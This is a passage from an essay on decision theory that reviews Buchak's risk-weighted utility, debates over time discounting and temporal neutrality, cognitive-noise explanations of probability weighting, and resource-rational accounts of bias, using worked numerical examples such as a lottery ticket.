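How bad this is depends on how Rhoda makes plans. The naive, sophisticated and resolute types from Skalse and Abate's gym example apply here too. A resolute Rhoda accepts the bonus and sticks to the million, so she loses nothing. A naive Rhoda accepts it expecting to keep the million, but then gambles. Buchak agrees that naive planning is irrational, because it leads people to choose worse strategies than others available to them.

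The disputed case is the sophisticated Rhoda, who refuses the bonus because she foresees her own later choice. Briggs says that she passes up a better strategy that was available to her, since she could have carried out every step. Buchak replies that planning around one's own later choices makes sense only if a person is a series of momentary selves who can't choose for one another, in which case the better strategy was never available to any of them. Like two players in a game, Rhoda today and Rhoda tomorrow may both act rationally and still reach a result that both dislike.

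If a person is instead one agent extended over time, Buchak thinks resolute planning is the natural policy. Buchak accepts that the theory then has a real drawback, because its defenders cannot both recommend sophisticated planning and hold people responsible for how their choices turn out as a series.

### The long run

The economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague a coin toss to win 200 dollars or lose 100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such tosses, which would gain 5,000 dollars on average with less than a 0.5% chance of an overall loss. Risk-weighted utility explains both answers. With r(p) = p² and linear utility, one toss scores −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25. Three or more tosses taken together have a positive score, and a hundred are worth more than 4,000 dollars.

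Johanna Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* uses this success as an objection. Almost every small gamble in a person's life is one of many, so a resolute planner should judge the whole series and accept nearly every favourable gamble, just as expected utility theory with a nearly straight utility curve would recommend. The everyday caution that Buchak set out to defend then seems to come from considering each gamble too narrowly. If a defender allows people to consider their gambles one by one, Thoma argues, their choices depend on how they happen to divide up their decisions, and the risk function no longer describes a steady trait.

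Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, accepts that cautious and risk-neutral people often agree when they face a long series of decisions, but finds that they can still disagree when the stakes are unusually high, when two options have the same expected value, when the risk attitude takes certain forms, or when the person is near the end of life and has few decisions left. Wilkinson also notes that the argument relies on resolute planning, which not everyone accepts.

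In one of Wilkinson's examples, a donor can either pay to cure one person of blindness or support lobbying with a 1% chance of preventing 101 cases. The lobbying prevents 1.01 cases on average, but with the squared risk function its weighted value, r(0.01) × 101, is about 0.01. The long-run argument is much stronger for a donor who will face thousands of such choices than for someone who will face one choice of this size.

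Thoma and Weisberg (2019) raise a related difficulty in *No escape from Allais*. The value of a million dollars depends on everything uncertain that follows. They argue that Buchak's theory properly applies only to prospects that include all of this later uncertainty, and that it then struggles to produce the Allais choices. Buchak has offered two replies, and Thoma and Weisberg find problems with both. The theory's best-known selling point, that it accounts for the Allais choices, is therefore less secure than it looks when outcomes are simple dollar amounts, but this objection doesn't imply that caution is irrational.

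### What about the lottery ticket?

Much of this debate concerns caution, but the weighting curve that researchers usually estimate is an inverted S. The 10-dollar ticket, which offers a 5% chance of 100 dollars, is worth 25 cents under the cautious curve r(p) = p² and about 13 dollars under an inverted S with γ = 0.61.

Both shapes can produce the Allais choices. On the bent curve, raising the probability from 10% to 11% adds about 0.009 to the weight, while raising it from 99% to 100% adds about 0.088. Accepting Buchak's defence of the Allais choices is therefore not enough to defend buying the ticket.

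The formal theory allows an inverted-S weighting curve, because the curve never decreases and runs from 0 to 1. Buchak also accepts that some people may reasonably give more weight to the best case than to the worst. But someone with the usual curve is hopeful about unlikely prizes and cautious about likely ones. A defender would have to explain why someone might want both, perhaps because they like a secure life with a small chance of transforming it. That preference is coherent, but a fitted value of γ is not evidence that the person has it.

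The long-run argument also counts more against the ticket buyer than against the cautious person. Suppose the buyer could get 100 independent tickets as a bundle for 1,000 dollars. Under the same weighting curve that makes one ticket worth 13 dollars to them, the bundle is worth only about 470, because the total from so many tickets is unlikely to be far from its average of 500. Someone who buys the tickets one at a time over several years therefore ends up with a collection they would have refused as a bundle. They might answer that each draw gave them a separate week of hope. In that case they value the hope, and the weighting curve measured it only indirectly.

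Buchak's defence does not cover two features of fitted models. First, cumulative prospect theory uses separate curves for gains and losses, whereas Buchak notes that risk-weighted utility treats them the same way. Second, in the mixture model of Peterson and colleagues, the weight on a probability changes with the other options available. Buchak defends a stable attitude to risk, so weights that shift between choices need another justification.

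### Reasons to want rewards sooner

We also need to distinguish the reasons people prefer earlier rewards. Most people would rather have 100 dollars today than in a year, and Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, gives three ordinary explanations. They could invest the money. They might expect to be richer next year, when 100 dollars would matter less to them. Or something might happen before then, such as their death, that would make the later payment useless.

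None of these involves caring less about the future itself. A person has a pure time preference if, with all of these absent, they still prefer an earlier good to a later one that they are certain would be just as good when it came. This preference can be steady, like δ, or take the form of present bias, like β.

A discount function fitted to payments mixes pure time preference with ordinary reasons for wanting money sooner. Suppose someone prefers 100 dollars now to 120 dollars in a month. Interest is a poor explanation because no bank pays 20% a month. Expecting to be richer is also a poor explanation because few people expect to be much richer in a month. Doubt about whether the later payment will arrive is more plausible, and discounting for that risk is sensible. The philosophical debate about pure time preference applies to the choice only if none of these reasons explains it.

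### The case for temporal neutrality

Temporal neutrality is the view that when a benefit or harm occurs within someone's life does not matter in itself. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, traces this view through several writers. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that a person's feelings a year from now should matter as much to them as their feelings in the next minute, provided they could forecast both equally well. The mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey called temporal bias "ethically indefensible". John Rawls disagreed with Sidgwick about many things but agreed with him about temporal neutrality (*Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*).

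Brink's view still allows a person who is neutral about time to discount uncertain benefits, to spend more in years when they can enjoy it more, and to save the best for last if an improving life is a better life. In each case, timing matters because it affects something else.

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined an extreme case, a man called Proximus who would accept intense pain later to avoid mild pain now. The blog post *Temporal Neutrality* (2007) calls this preference irrational, on the grounds that a mere difference in timing cannot be a reason for anything. It also describes Parfit's challenge to that principle. Most people are relieved when an operation is over, so they care less about past pain than about future pain of the same intensity. If timing can never matter, that relief seems to be a mistake too. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) treats the demand for equal concern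 across time as a claim that many people accept and that needs a defence.

One defence appeals to compensation. If I suffer now to be happier later, I receive the benefit myself, whereas nobody compensates me if I suffer to make you happier. Sidgwick saw a possible challenge to this. Someone who asks why they should give up their own happiness for a stranger's can also ask why they should give up a pleasure today for a greater one in ten years, when today's self will not be there to enjoy it.

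Brink answers that it makes little sense to owe compensation to today's self. A momentary self does not last long enough to act or be repaid, and much of what people value, such as raising a child or finishing a book, takes time. Longer stages of a life overlap in countless ways, so it's unclear which of them would have a grievance. This is a strong reason to think about whole lives, but a weaker argument that every part of a life must count equally, because someone could judge their life as a whole and still prefer its pleasures to come early.

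If temporal neutrality is correct, steady discounting (δ) and present bias (β) are both errors whenever they reflect pure time preference. An assistant that accepted neutrality would correct both, and would recommend far more saving and exercise than most people choose even when they plan calmly.

### Is a distant future self partly someone else?

The best-known defence of discounting comes from Parfit. He argued that people have a special concern for their own futures partly because memories, intentions, beliefs and traits connect them psychologically to their future selves. These connections weaken over the years, so a person might reasonably care less about a distant future self. Strictly speaking, this person discounts for lost connections rather than for time.

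Ahmed considers this the best justification but argues that it fails. Connections fade at different speeds. Suppose, unrealistically, that a person loses half of their memories and a fifth of their character traits each day, and that memories and traits count equally. The share of connections that remain is 65% after one day, 44.5% after two and about 32% after three. Moving a pleasure from the first day to the second reduces it to 68% of its first-day value, while moving it from the second to the third reduces it to 72% of its second-day value. The discount rate falls with distance, as in hyperbolic discounting, because the fragile connections disappear early and the durable ones remain.

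Someone whose discount rate falls with delay, and who applies the same pattern afresh each day, will accept trades that leave them worse off. In Ahmed's deliberately exaggerated example, a person on Monday treats one unit of well-being on Thursday as worth 0.8 units on Wednesday. On Tuesday, when both days are closer, the same person treats it as worth only 0.2 units on Wednesday.

| | Wednesday | Thursday |
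|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 60 |
| After giving up 20 on Wednesday for 30 on Thursday (Monday's trade) | 40 | 90 |
| After giving up 40 on Thursday for 10 on Wednesday (Tuesday's trade) | 50 | 50 |

Each trade looks good when the person makes it, but together they leave the person with 10 fewer units on each day. Foresight alone doesn't prevent this loss. A person who knows on Monday that they will accept Tuesday's offer in any case will still accept the first trade. Refusing it would leave them with 70 and 20 units, which is worth 86 by Monday's standards, while accepting both trades is worth 90.

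Ahmed's argument does not apply to discounting at a constant rate, which gives a one-day delay the same weight whenever it occurs. Nor does it apply to someone whose patience grows over the years at exactly the right rate, though Ahmed reasonably asks why the calendar date should make anyone more patient. The argument therefore weakens Parfit's reason for discounting. Discounting at a constant rate remains safe from exploitation, but Parfit's reason does not support it.

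### Steady discounting and present bias

Many economists treat steady, exponential discounting as the rational standard. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, points out that the condition behind it, that equal delays count equally, has little appeal in itself. Ramsey and the economist Paul Samuelson, who helped introduce the exponential form, both declined to present it as a norm. Callender traces its later status as a norm to proofs, beginning with Robert Strotz's in 1955, that any other form can lead people to reverse their preferences merely because time has passed.

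That gives steady discounting a practical advantage over present bias, but it doesn't show that caring less about the future is reasonable. A defender of discounting can say that a preference needs no deeper justification if it rests on no false belief and isn't self-defeating. People are allowed to prefer the sea to the mountains, and perhaps they may prefer sooner to later in the same way. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds it surprisingly hard to justify the common-sense view that some ways of caring about time are rational and others are not.

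If such a defence works, it may justify more than economists would like. A reply to Callender, *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, argues that anyone who permits people to favour the near future should also permit them to do so inconsistently. The argument has some force, because economists who don't ask people to justify valuing next year less can hardly ask them to justify discounting a reward more for the first month of delay than for the second.

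Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, go further and argue that people who look ahead properly must be inconsistent over time. In their view, such people care about their overall well-being in each future period, not only their enjoyment in it, and that well-being already includes how they will then regard the periods after it.

A small example shows how this can produce present bias. Suppose someone's well-being this month is this month's enjoyment, plus 0.8 times next month's well-being, plus 0.16 times that of the month after, plus 0.032 times that of the third month, and so on, with each weight a fifth of the one before. Enjoyment two months away then counts directly, with a weight of 0.16, and through next month's well-being, with a weight of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, for a total of 0.8. Enjoyment one month or three months away also gets 0.8. This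 person behaves exactly like the one with β = 0.8 and δ = 1, although they haven't miscalculated anything.

This is probably the best case for treating β as part of someone's values. A critic can object that it counts the same enjoyment several times, and that next month should count only for what the person will feel then. Fitted values of β can't show whether a person cares about their future in this layered way or finds immediate rewards hard to resist.

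### Who is mistaken when a plan reverses?

A year ahead, the person with β = 0.8 plans to wait for the 120 dollars, but when the time comes they take the 100. One of the two choices could be an error. Or the person's earlier and later selves could want different things, each for its own reasons, as two people might.

The second description fits the momentary-selves view that Buchak discussed in connection with Rhoda. On that view, the earlier self can tempt, warn or restrain the later one but cannot choose for it. If neither self misjudges its own interests, neither has made an error, even though the result may be unfortunate. In that case, an assistant that locks the money away takes the earlier self's side in a dispute, and it needs a better reason than that the earlier self planned first.

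If a person is one agent extended over time, the reversal looks more like a failure, because the person had a plan and did not carry it out. Brink compares a person to a rope, whose strands are real but matter mainly as parts of the whole. A person's earlier and later selves share a body and need each other's cooperation to achieve almost anything, so they have good reason to keep to shared plans.

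Even this view doesn't automatically favour the earlier plan, because people sometimes plan badly and are right to change their minds. Temporal neutrality would settle the example, since counting both payments in full makes the 120 dollars better. The earlier plan agrees with neutrality as long as the person's steady monthly discount factor, δ, is above about 0.83. Someone with a lower δ would plan, even a year ahead, to take the 100 dollars, and a neutral observer would reject that plan.

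A preference reversal is also less serious than a loss that the person never wants. Suppose someone is entitled to 100 dollars and, a year ahead, pays 1 dollar to exchange it for 120 dollars at a later date. When the 100 dollars is about to become available, they pay another dollar to change back. They are now 2 dollars worse off than when they started, and at both times they would have preferred to skip the two exchanges. Taking the 100 dollars might express a preference, but it is very hard to say the same of paying twice to get it.

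### Which features have serious defenders?

A stable attitude to risk has the most developed defence. Buchak gives a reason to respect it, and Wilkinson shows that it can still make a difference over a lifetime. Much of economics supports steady discounting, which also avoids exploitation, although Sidgwick's successors reject it when it reflects pure time preference. Inverted-S probability weighting and present bias are harder to defend. Defending inverted-S weighting requires a reason for combining hope with caution, and defending present bias requires something like Galperti and Strulovici's layered concern for the future.

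Almost nobody defends choosing a dominated option, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. Buchak and Briggs agree that this is irrational and disagree only about which options count as available. It is the failing that is easiest to call an error, but neither γ nor β measures it, because it depends on how people handle a series of choices and the curves are fitted to separate ones. Two people with β = 0.8 may respond quite differently to the exchanges above. A naive one pays twice, while a resolute one pays once and then waits for the 120 dollars.

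## Could the same weighting come from imprecise perception of numbers?

Buchak's defence assumes that the ticket buyer has grasped the stated 5% and responds to it in their own way. But the mind may represent numbers only approximately, as it does when someone judges at a glance how many dots are on a screen. Someone who cares only about money could then act as if 5% were 13%. Economists use the term cognitive noise for this random imprecision in how the mind represents amounts, probabilities and delays.

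### Noisy amounts and small gambles

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, used this idea to explain why people turn down small gambles that favour them. Rabin's result shows that a flattening utility curve explains these refusals badly. They started from research on judging numbers of dots at a glance. People tell 100 dots from 120 about as well as 10 from 12, because accuracy depends on the ratio. They also overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones, and the crossover point depends on the range of numbers they have seen. There is evidence that people perceive numbers written as digits with similar imprecision. When people estimate the prices of products, for instance, the spread of their answers grows in proportion to the price.

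In the model, a person chooses between a sure amount C and a probability p of winning X. Each amount leaves a trace in the mind. The trace of X, written r_X, is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean log X and variance ν², and C leaves a trace r_C of the same kind. The person also has prior expectations about the amounts on offer, whose logarithms vary around some average with variance σ². Bayes's rule combines the two. The best estimate of the logarithm lies between the trace and the prior average, and the weight on the trace is

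b = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

which is below 1 whenever there is any noise. The best estimate of the amount itself is then

E[X | r_X] = exp(a + b × r_X)

with the same constant a for X and C. Someone who wants as much money as possible on average, and who knows p exactly, takes the gamble if p × E[X | r_X] is greater than E[C | r_C]. After taking logarithms, the constant drops out and the condition becomes

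r_X − r_C > (1/b) × log(1/p)

On average, the difference between the traces is log(X/C). The person is therefore indifferent, in the sense of taking the gamble exactly half the time, when

X/C = p^(−1/b)

A fair gamble has X/C = 1/p. Because b is below 1, the person needs more than that.

Suppose the noise has half the spread of the prior, so that b = 0.8. This person needs a prize of about 23.78 dollars to give up a sure 10 dollars for a coin toss, when 20 would be fair. This happens without any dislike of risk, because both estimates shrink towards the prior. The shrinkage compresses the ratio between them, so a prize 2.38 times the sure amount typically looks only twice as large. The required ratio is the same for 10 cents as for 10 dollars, whereas with a smooth utility curve the person would become less cautious as the stakes got smaller.

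The same noise also makes choices erratic. The probability of taking the gamble is

P(gamble) = Φ( [log(X/C) − (1/b) × log(1/p)] / (√2 × ν) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the hybrid models described earlier, the curves and the noise parameter η are separate, so a person could be cautious and consistent or cautious and erratic. Here a larger ν makes someone both more erratic and more cautious.

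### Testing the account of small gambles

Khaw and colleagues first fitted the formula to one participant in a 1951 experiment, who repeatedly decided whether to pay 5 cents for a 50% chance of a prize. With σ = 0.26 and ν = 0.07, the formula gives an indifference point of about 10.5 cents for the prize, close to the observed 10.7 cents.

They then ran their own experiment with 20 students at Columbia University, who each made several hundred choices between a sure amount of money and a 58% chance of winning a prize. The sure amounts ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the prizes were one to four times as large. The researchers repeated the same choices several times in random order to measure how often each student changed their mind. They avoided round numbers to discourage exact arithmetic, but they accept that a careful person can work out such problems precisely. Their results therefore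 concern quick judgements, though they suspect many everyday decisions are of this kind.

As the model predicts, how often students gambled depended mainly on the ratio X/C and hardly at all on the size of the amounts. After adjusting for the number of parameters, a single curve in X/C fitted the choices of 19 of the 20 students better than a separate curve for each sure amount. The model also fitted much better than standard models with a curved utility function and added random error. The curve for the largest sure amount differed somewhat from the others, and an earlier experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that people became more cautious when real stakes rose to hundreds of dollars. Ordinary diminishing utility may matter more at that level.

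The more erratic students also tended to be more cautious. Khaw and colleagues illustrate this with a prior spread of σ = 0.35. A student with ν = 0.07 would then need a prize of $17.62 to give up a sure $10, barely above the fair prize of $17.24, while a student with ν = 0.35 would need $29.73. A theory with separate parameters for taste and noise allows this correlation but does not predict it.

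### From amounts to probabilities

The stated probability can also leave a noisy trace. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so Woodford (2025), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Choice under Risk*, works with log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which have no limits. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 5% has log-odds of −2.94. The trace is the true log-odds plus noise, and the person again shrinks it towards a prior. The typical estimate, which plays the part of the weighting function, satisfies

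log(w/(1 − w)) = s × log(p/(1 − p)) + (1 − s) × log(p₀/(1 − p₀))

The slope s is between 0 and 1 and falls as noise increases. The estimate equals the stated probability at p₀, is too high below p₀, and is too low above it. When the noise and the spread of the prior are both small, s is again σ²/(σ² + ν²) and p₀ is the centre of the prior. With more uncertainty, s is lower than this formula gives, because averaging over many possible odds pulls the estimate further towards one half.

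Suppose s = 0.54 and p₀ = 0.35. For the lottery ticket, the estimated log-odds are 0.54 × (−2.94) + 0.46 × (−0.62) = −1.87, which correspond to a probability of 13%. The table compares this curve with the one that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to gains, which has γ = 0.61.

| Stated probability | Tversky and Kahneman's curve | Noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
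| 25% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 75% | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The curves differ by about 0.01 at most. A person who loves long shots and a person who loves money but perceives probabilities with noise would both pay about 13 dollars for the ticket, and an analyst could not tell them apart from any realistic number of average prices. The match is not evidence for noise, because an analyst can choose both s and p₀ to produce it. Woodford also shows a fit by Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney, who used Tversky and Kahneman's data points rather than their formula and got a slope of 0.60 and a crossing point of 0.40. Economists had long used the same two-parameter equation simply to describe how people weight probabilities.

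### How could an experiment tell taste from noise?

If the weighting curve comes from noisy estimates of the odds, it should change when someone states the odds more clearly, and it should depend on which other gambles the person saw in the same session. There is no obvious reason for either to affect a taste for long shots.

Making the odds clearer reduces the bend. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) cites an experiment by Ryan Oprea and Ferdinand Vieider in which participants who could watch several draws from a lottery valued it closer to its average payout. This resembles the test suggested earlier of showing the ticket buyer 1,000 draws. The paper also cites work by Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber in which valuations departed further from the average payout when the probabilities were harder to read. Similar biases appear in tasks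 with no risk, such as estimating proportions.

Measuring how precisely someone perceives numbers in a separate task provides a stronger test than inferring it from their gambles. Miguel Barretto-Garcia and colleagues, including Woodford, did this in a 2023 study using a purely perceptual task and brain scans, according to Woodford's research page, *Models of Imprecise Cognition*. People with more precise representations of number made less variable financial choices and seemed less averse to risk. Presenting the outcomes in a noisier format made people more averse to risk. The correlation could have other causes, such as education, but changing the format directly alters precision.

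The range of recent stakes also affects choices. Khaw and colleagues (2021) describe an experiment by Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin in which choices became less erratic when the amounts on offer varied less. One explanation is that the mind has a limited capacity for telling amounts apart and spreads it over the range it expects. This finding is limited evidence about caution, because in the version of the model that Khaw and colleagues propose for it, ν changes in proportion to σ, so b stays the same. A narrower range then makes choices steadier without moving the indifference point.

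The evidence on probabilities bears more directly on the weighting curve. In *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, Frydman and Jin (2023) changed which probabilities participants expected to see and asked them about those expectations. Participants' valuations were more sensitive to differences between probabilities they thought were common. If the same holds outside the laboratory, a weighting curve fitted to someone who mostly sees low probabilities might not describe how they would treat moderate ones.

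*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* separates the part of the curve that moves from the part that doesn't. It divides the distortion into three effects:

- An estimate can't go beyond 0 or 1, so near those limits noise pushes it inwards.
- Estimates move away from regions where the mind is most precise.
- Estimates move towards values that the person expects to be common.

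The first effect can't explain the weighting curve by itself, because it is strongest near 0 and 1, where the curve's distortion disappears. The second effect can, if people are most precise near 0 and 1. Suppose the noisy signal suggests 10%. People perceive probabilities just above 10% less precisely than those just below it, so the true value is more likely to be a larger probability that noise has shifted down than a smaller one shifted up. The best estimate is therefore above 10%.

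The researchers tested this on data from 86 people who judged the percentage of dots of one colour. They estimated how precise people were at each probability from the data instead of assuming log-odds. Precision was U-shaped, with peaks near 0 and 1, and had the same shape in data on lottery prices and risky choices. In a new experiment, most of the dot percentages fell into two clusters. The expectations inferred from people's answers followed the clusters, while the precision curve kept its U shape. Part of a weighting curve may therefore stay fixed across situations because of how people perceive probabilities, so stability doesn't show that the curve reflects a preference.

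Less time or attention should also increase noise. Several studies have found that people make more cautious choices while they hold a list of letters or numbers in memory. Sebastian Olschewski and colleagues found that such a task made choices more random but not significantly more cautious, though Khaw and colleagues object that this study's measure of caution assumed a model that fits their own data poorly. In a related model from *Risk Perception* (Netzer, Robson and colleagues, 2024), a hurried person gathers fewer impressions and relies more on prior expectations, which exaggerates whatever attitude to risk they already seemed to have. The paper cites experimental evidence of this effect. Many psychologists would instead say that pressure gives emotion more influence over the choice, and the effect alone can't rule that out.

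In the 2022 study, 28 people stated how much they would pay for lotteries with different probabilities and prizes. As the prize grew, their bids fell relative to the lottery's average payout. At a 20% chance of winning, they bid more than the average payout for small prizes and less for large ones. A model of noisy perception reproduced these patterns with three free parameters. It also predicts that the price someone states for a lottery will generally differ from the sure amount at which they would choose the lottery half the time, because the two tasks require them to compare different quantities. Experiments have often found such a difference. Prospect theory gives a lottery one value however the experimenter asks, so anyone who interprets the weighting as a taste would have to say which of the two methods reveals it.

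Woodford reports which sources of noise this model needs, using a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. Removing the noise about probabilities raises the score from 3,236 to 4,005, while removing the noise about prizes raises it to 3,242. The model's fit in this experiment therefore depends much more on imprecise probabilities than on imprecise prizes. The 2021 experiment could not have shown this, because the chance of winning never changed.

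Oprea and Woodford (2026), in *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise*, review the growing evidence and argue that imprecision accounts for many of the best-known anomalies in behavioural economics. They say it should produce coarser decisions, random variation in choices and a feeling of uncertainty, all together. They also expect people to save mental effort for where it matters, which would explain why seemingly irrelevant features affect choices. Both have helped to develop the theory, so their review presents its supporters' view.

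Tastes that change with context could explain any one of these findings. Explaining all of them this way is harder, because it would take a separate reason for each why a liking for long shots should weaken after a few draws, vary with recently seen probabilities and depend on the method of asking.

### Noise that only looks like weighting

Noise can also produce a curved weighting function without any misperception. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, consider a person whose tastes vary a little from one choice to the next and who also makes random slips when responding. This person weights probabilities correctly on average, but would appear to overweight small probabilities in a standard analysis of their choices.

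In one of their examples, a person chooses between a 1% chance of 10 dollars and a sure 10 cents, which is the gamble's average payout. The weighting formula has a parameter γ, with no distortion at γ = 1, and the person's γ varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. At γ = 0.5, the gamble feels worth about 1.17 dollars, which is 1.07 more than the sure amount. At γ = 1.5, it feels worth almost nothing, but that is only 10 cents less than the sure amount. Under the logit rule with a noise parameter of 1 per dollar, the person gambles 74% of the time at γ = 0.5 and 48% at γ = 1.5. If these two values are equally common, the person gambles 61% of the time overall and seems to love long shots.

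When the choice is between a 99% chance of 10 dollars and a sure 9.90, the variation instead makes the sure amount more popular, so the two choices together produce the usual inverted S. Bhatia and Loomes also reproduce the version of Allais's pattern in which both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. When they simulated people with varying tastes and fitted a model that allowed only for random slips, the estimate of γ was too low at every true value they tried.

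This is a direct problem for hybrid models because most combine fixed curves with the logit rule and so allow only for slips. A network trained this way can fit daily variation in someone's mood as a bend in w(p). Asking for prices instead of choices doesn't avoid the problem. Wilcox (2016) finds that if people follow expected utility theory but their utility curves vary at random, their average stated prices can look exactly like those of someone with an inverted-S weighting function.

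Variation in people's tastes can also distort comparisons between them. In one of Bhatia and Loomes's examples, a man takes a fair coin toss 53% of the time and a woman 47%, although he is on average the more cautious of the two. He gambles more often only because his tastes vary more. An assistant that estimated each person's curve without allowing for this variation could wrongly rank him as the more risk-seeking.

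Other researchers doubt that noise is enough. In *Noise and Bias*, Alos Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2025) propose that people sometimes compare values imprecisely and sometimes use a shortcut, which in lottery choices might be to take whatever is certain. They tested the idea in two experiments, one on judgements of probability and one on the extra attraction of sure outcomes. They report that imprecision and a mixture of rules together explain the results, but neither does alone.

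If imprecise perception of numbers can produce the same weighting, a fitted γ can combine several causes that call for different treatment. Presenting the odds more clearly would help with imprecise perception, but it might do nothing for a person who sees a guaranteed prize and stops thinking. Variation in taste requires a better statistical model but no correction of the person.

### When is a misperception a mistake?

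Even if noise produced the ticket buyer's whole curve, we could not conclude from that alone that the purchase was a mistake and that an assistant should use the true 5%. Khaw and colleagues (2021) come close to this conclusion when they write that people often fail to choose what would serve their "true objectives". But they assumed those objectives and did not discover them in the experiments. In their model, they assume that people want as much money as possible on average when stakes are small, and they explain every departure from that aim by noise.

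Netzer and colleagues make the same kind of assumption openly. In their example, a traveller is deciding whether to insure a suitcase, and they stipulate that the traveller's real preferences are neutral towards a risk this small. The traveller imagines various outcomes, averages the impressions they leave and converts the average back into money. If impressions grow with the square root of the amount, a coin toss that pays 100 dollars or nothing leaves impressions of 10 and 0, and their average of 5 converts back to 25 dollars. Someone with a square-root utility curve and no misperception would also value the toss at 25 dollars. Netzer and colleagues conclude that the fitted curve reflects errors in combining impressions rather than the traveller's welfare. This conclusion follows from their stipulation about the traveller's preferences.

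For amounts of money, the assumption is usually reasonable. A prize of 23.78 dollars buys the same things however large it looked, so a person who wants those things would want the assistant to use the true figure. But people sometimes value a quantity as they perceive it. Someone choosing a reading lamp wants it to look bright enough, and it would be odd to call their choice an error because perceived brightness doesn't rise in proportion to the light emitted.

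The lottery ticket could be like the money or the lamp. If the buyer wants to end up richer, how often such tickets win matters. If they are paying for a week of hope, how likely winning feels may matter instead. The noise is then part of what makes the ticket enjoyable, and an assistant that removed it would take away something the buyer wanted. Both buyers could have the same traces, prior and value of s.

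Noise might also explain only part of the bend. Suppose separate tests of the buyer's number sense implied that noise makes a 5% chance seem like 9%, while the buyer's choices implied a weight of 13%. An assistant that replaced the 13% with 5% would correct the misperception but also override a liking for long shots. To correct only the misperception, it would have to estimate what the buyer would pay if they perceived the odds accurately, and that price could still be above 5 dollars.

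## If a bias is the best use of limited resources, is it still an error?

In the models of noisy perception, the ticket buyer combines an imprecise signal with prior expectations as well as anyone could, so their 13% is wrong but not careless. Several researchers argue more broadly that many supposed biases result from a good decision procedure working with limited mental resources or under uncertainty. The buyer may therefore not be foolish, but an assistant would still have to decide whether to buy the ticket.

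### The best procedure once thinking has a cost

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define resource rationality as the best use of limited mental resources. They ask which procedure for choosing is best, instead of which choice is best. For a given decision, the resource-rational procedure is

h* = the h in H that maximizes E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h]

H contains only procedures that a human brain can run, and u measures how good the result is. The cost covers the time and mental effort a procedure takes, valued by what else the person could have done with them.

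Suppose a quick guess leads someone to buy one in four of the 10-dollar tickets they are offered, losing an average of 5 dollars on each one they buy. Guessing costs them an average of 1.25 dollars per offer. That is better than working out the average payout if the calculation takes 2 dollars' worth of time, but worse if it takes 50 cents' worth.

Solving this maximization would take people more thought than the original decision, so Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, learning and development have mostly solved it already and left people with simple rules. One such rule is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. For example, someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5 might take the second without looking at the rest, because its lowest payoff is $5.50.

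Lieder and Griffiths suggest reserving the term "cognitive bias" for departures from resource rationality, rather than from logic or expected utility theory. Yet in the same article they present the approach as a method for building models, not as a new standard for judging people. They write that it could become a standard once researchers have measured the mind's limits independently, which is difficult and still uncommon.

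### Why the jackpot comes to mind

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu give the most detailed application to risky choice in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*. They assume that people judge an option by imagining a few of its possible outcomes. The obvious method is to imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability and average the results. The resulting estimate is right on average, but a small sample will often miss a rare but very important outcome.

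Their example is Russian roulette with a six-round revolver. The player has five chances in six of a small thrill (utility 1) and one chance in six of dying (utility minus 1 billion). Someone who imagined outcomes at their true frequencies would need 51 samples to refuse the game at least 99.99% of the time. If the chance of disaster were one in a million, they would need almost 700,000 samples to have an even chance of imagining it even once.

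With few samples, it is better to favour outcomes that have a lot at stake. Let Δu(o) be how much better or worse outcome o is than the alternative. In utility-weighted sampling, the person imagines o with probability

q(o) ∝ p(o) × |Δu(o)|

Death then comes to mind first more than 99.99% of the time, so one sample is enough. To correct for imagining extreme outcomes too often, the person weights each sample by 1/|Δu(o)| when averaging. This cancels the size of the outcome and leaves only its sign, so the person just has to count which option more of the imagined outcomes favour.

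The resulting estimate is biased, but it varies much less from one attempt to the next. Its expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. As the number of samples grows, the squared bias shrinks faster than the variance, so Lieder and colleagues derive their formula by minimizing the variance. They then simplify it, because the exact version requires the person to know the answer in advance. The formula is therefore only approximately optimal, and the argument for it is weakest when the person draws very few samples, which is when the formula is attractive.

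In one of their worked examples, a person chooses between a sure dollar and a gamble with a 10% chance of winning 99 dollars and a 90% chance of losing 1. Each outcome of the gamble comes to mind in proportion to its probability times its difference from the sure dollar. Winning is 98 dollars better and losing is 2 dollars worse, so the ratio is 0.10 × 98 to 0.90 × 2, and the person imagines winning about 84% of the time. The table compares this gamble with the 10-dollar ticket for someone who imagines two outcomes, breaks ties at random and wants as much money as possible on average.

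| Choice | Better option | Wrong choices, true frequencies | Average loss | Wrong choices, utility-weighted | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble for 99 dollars or a sure dollar | Gamble, by 8 dollars | 81% | $6.48 | 16% | $1.24 |
| 10-dollar ticket | Decline, by 5 dollars | 10% | $0.49 | 32% | $1.61 |

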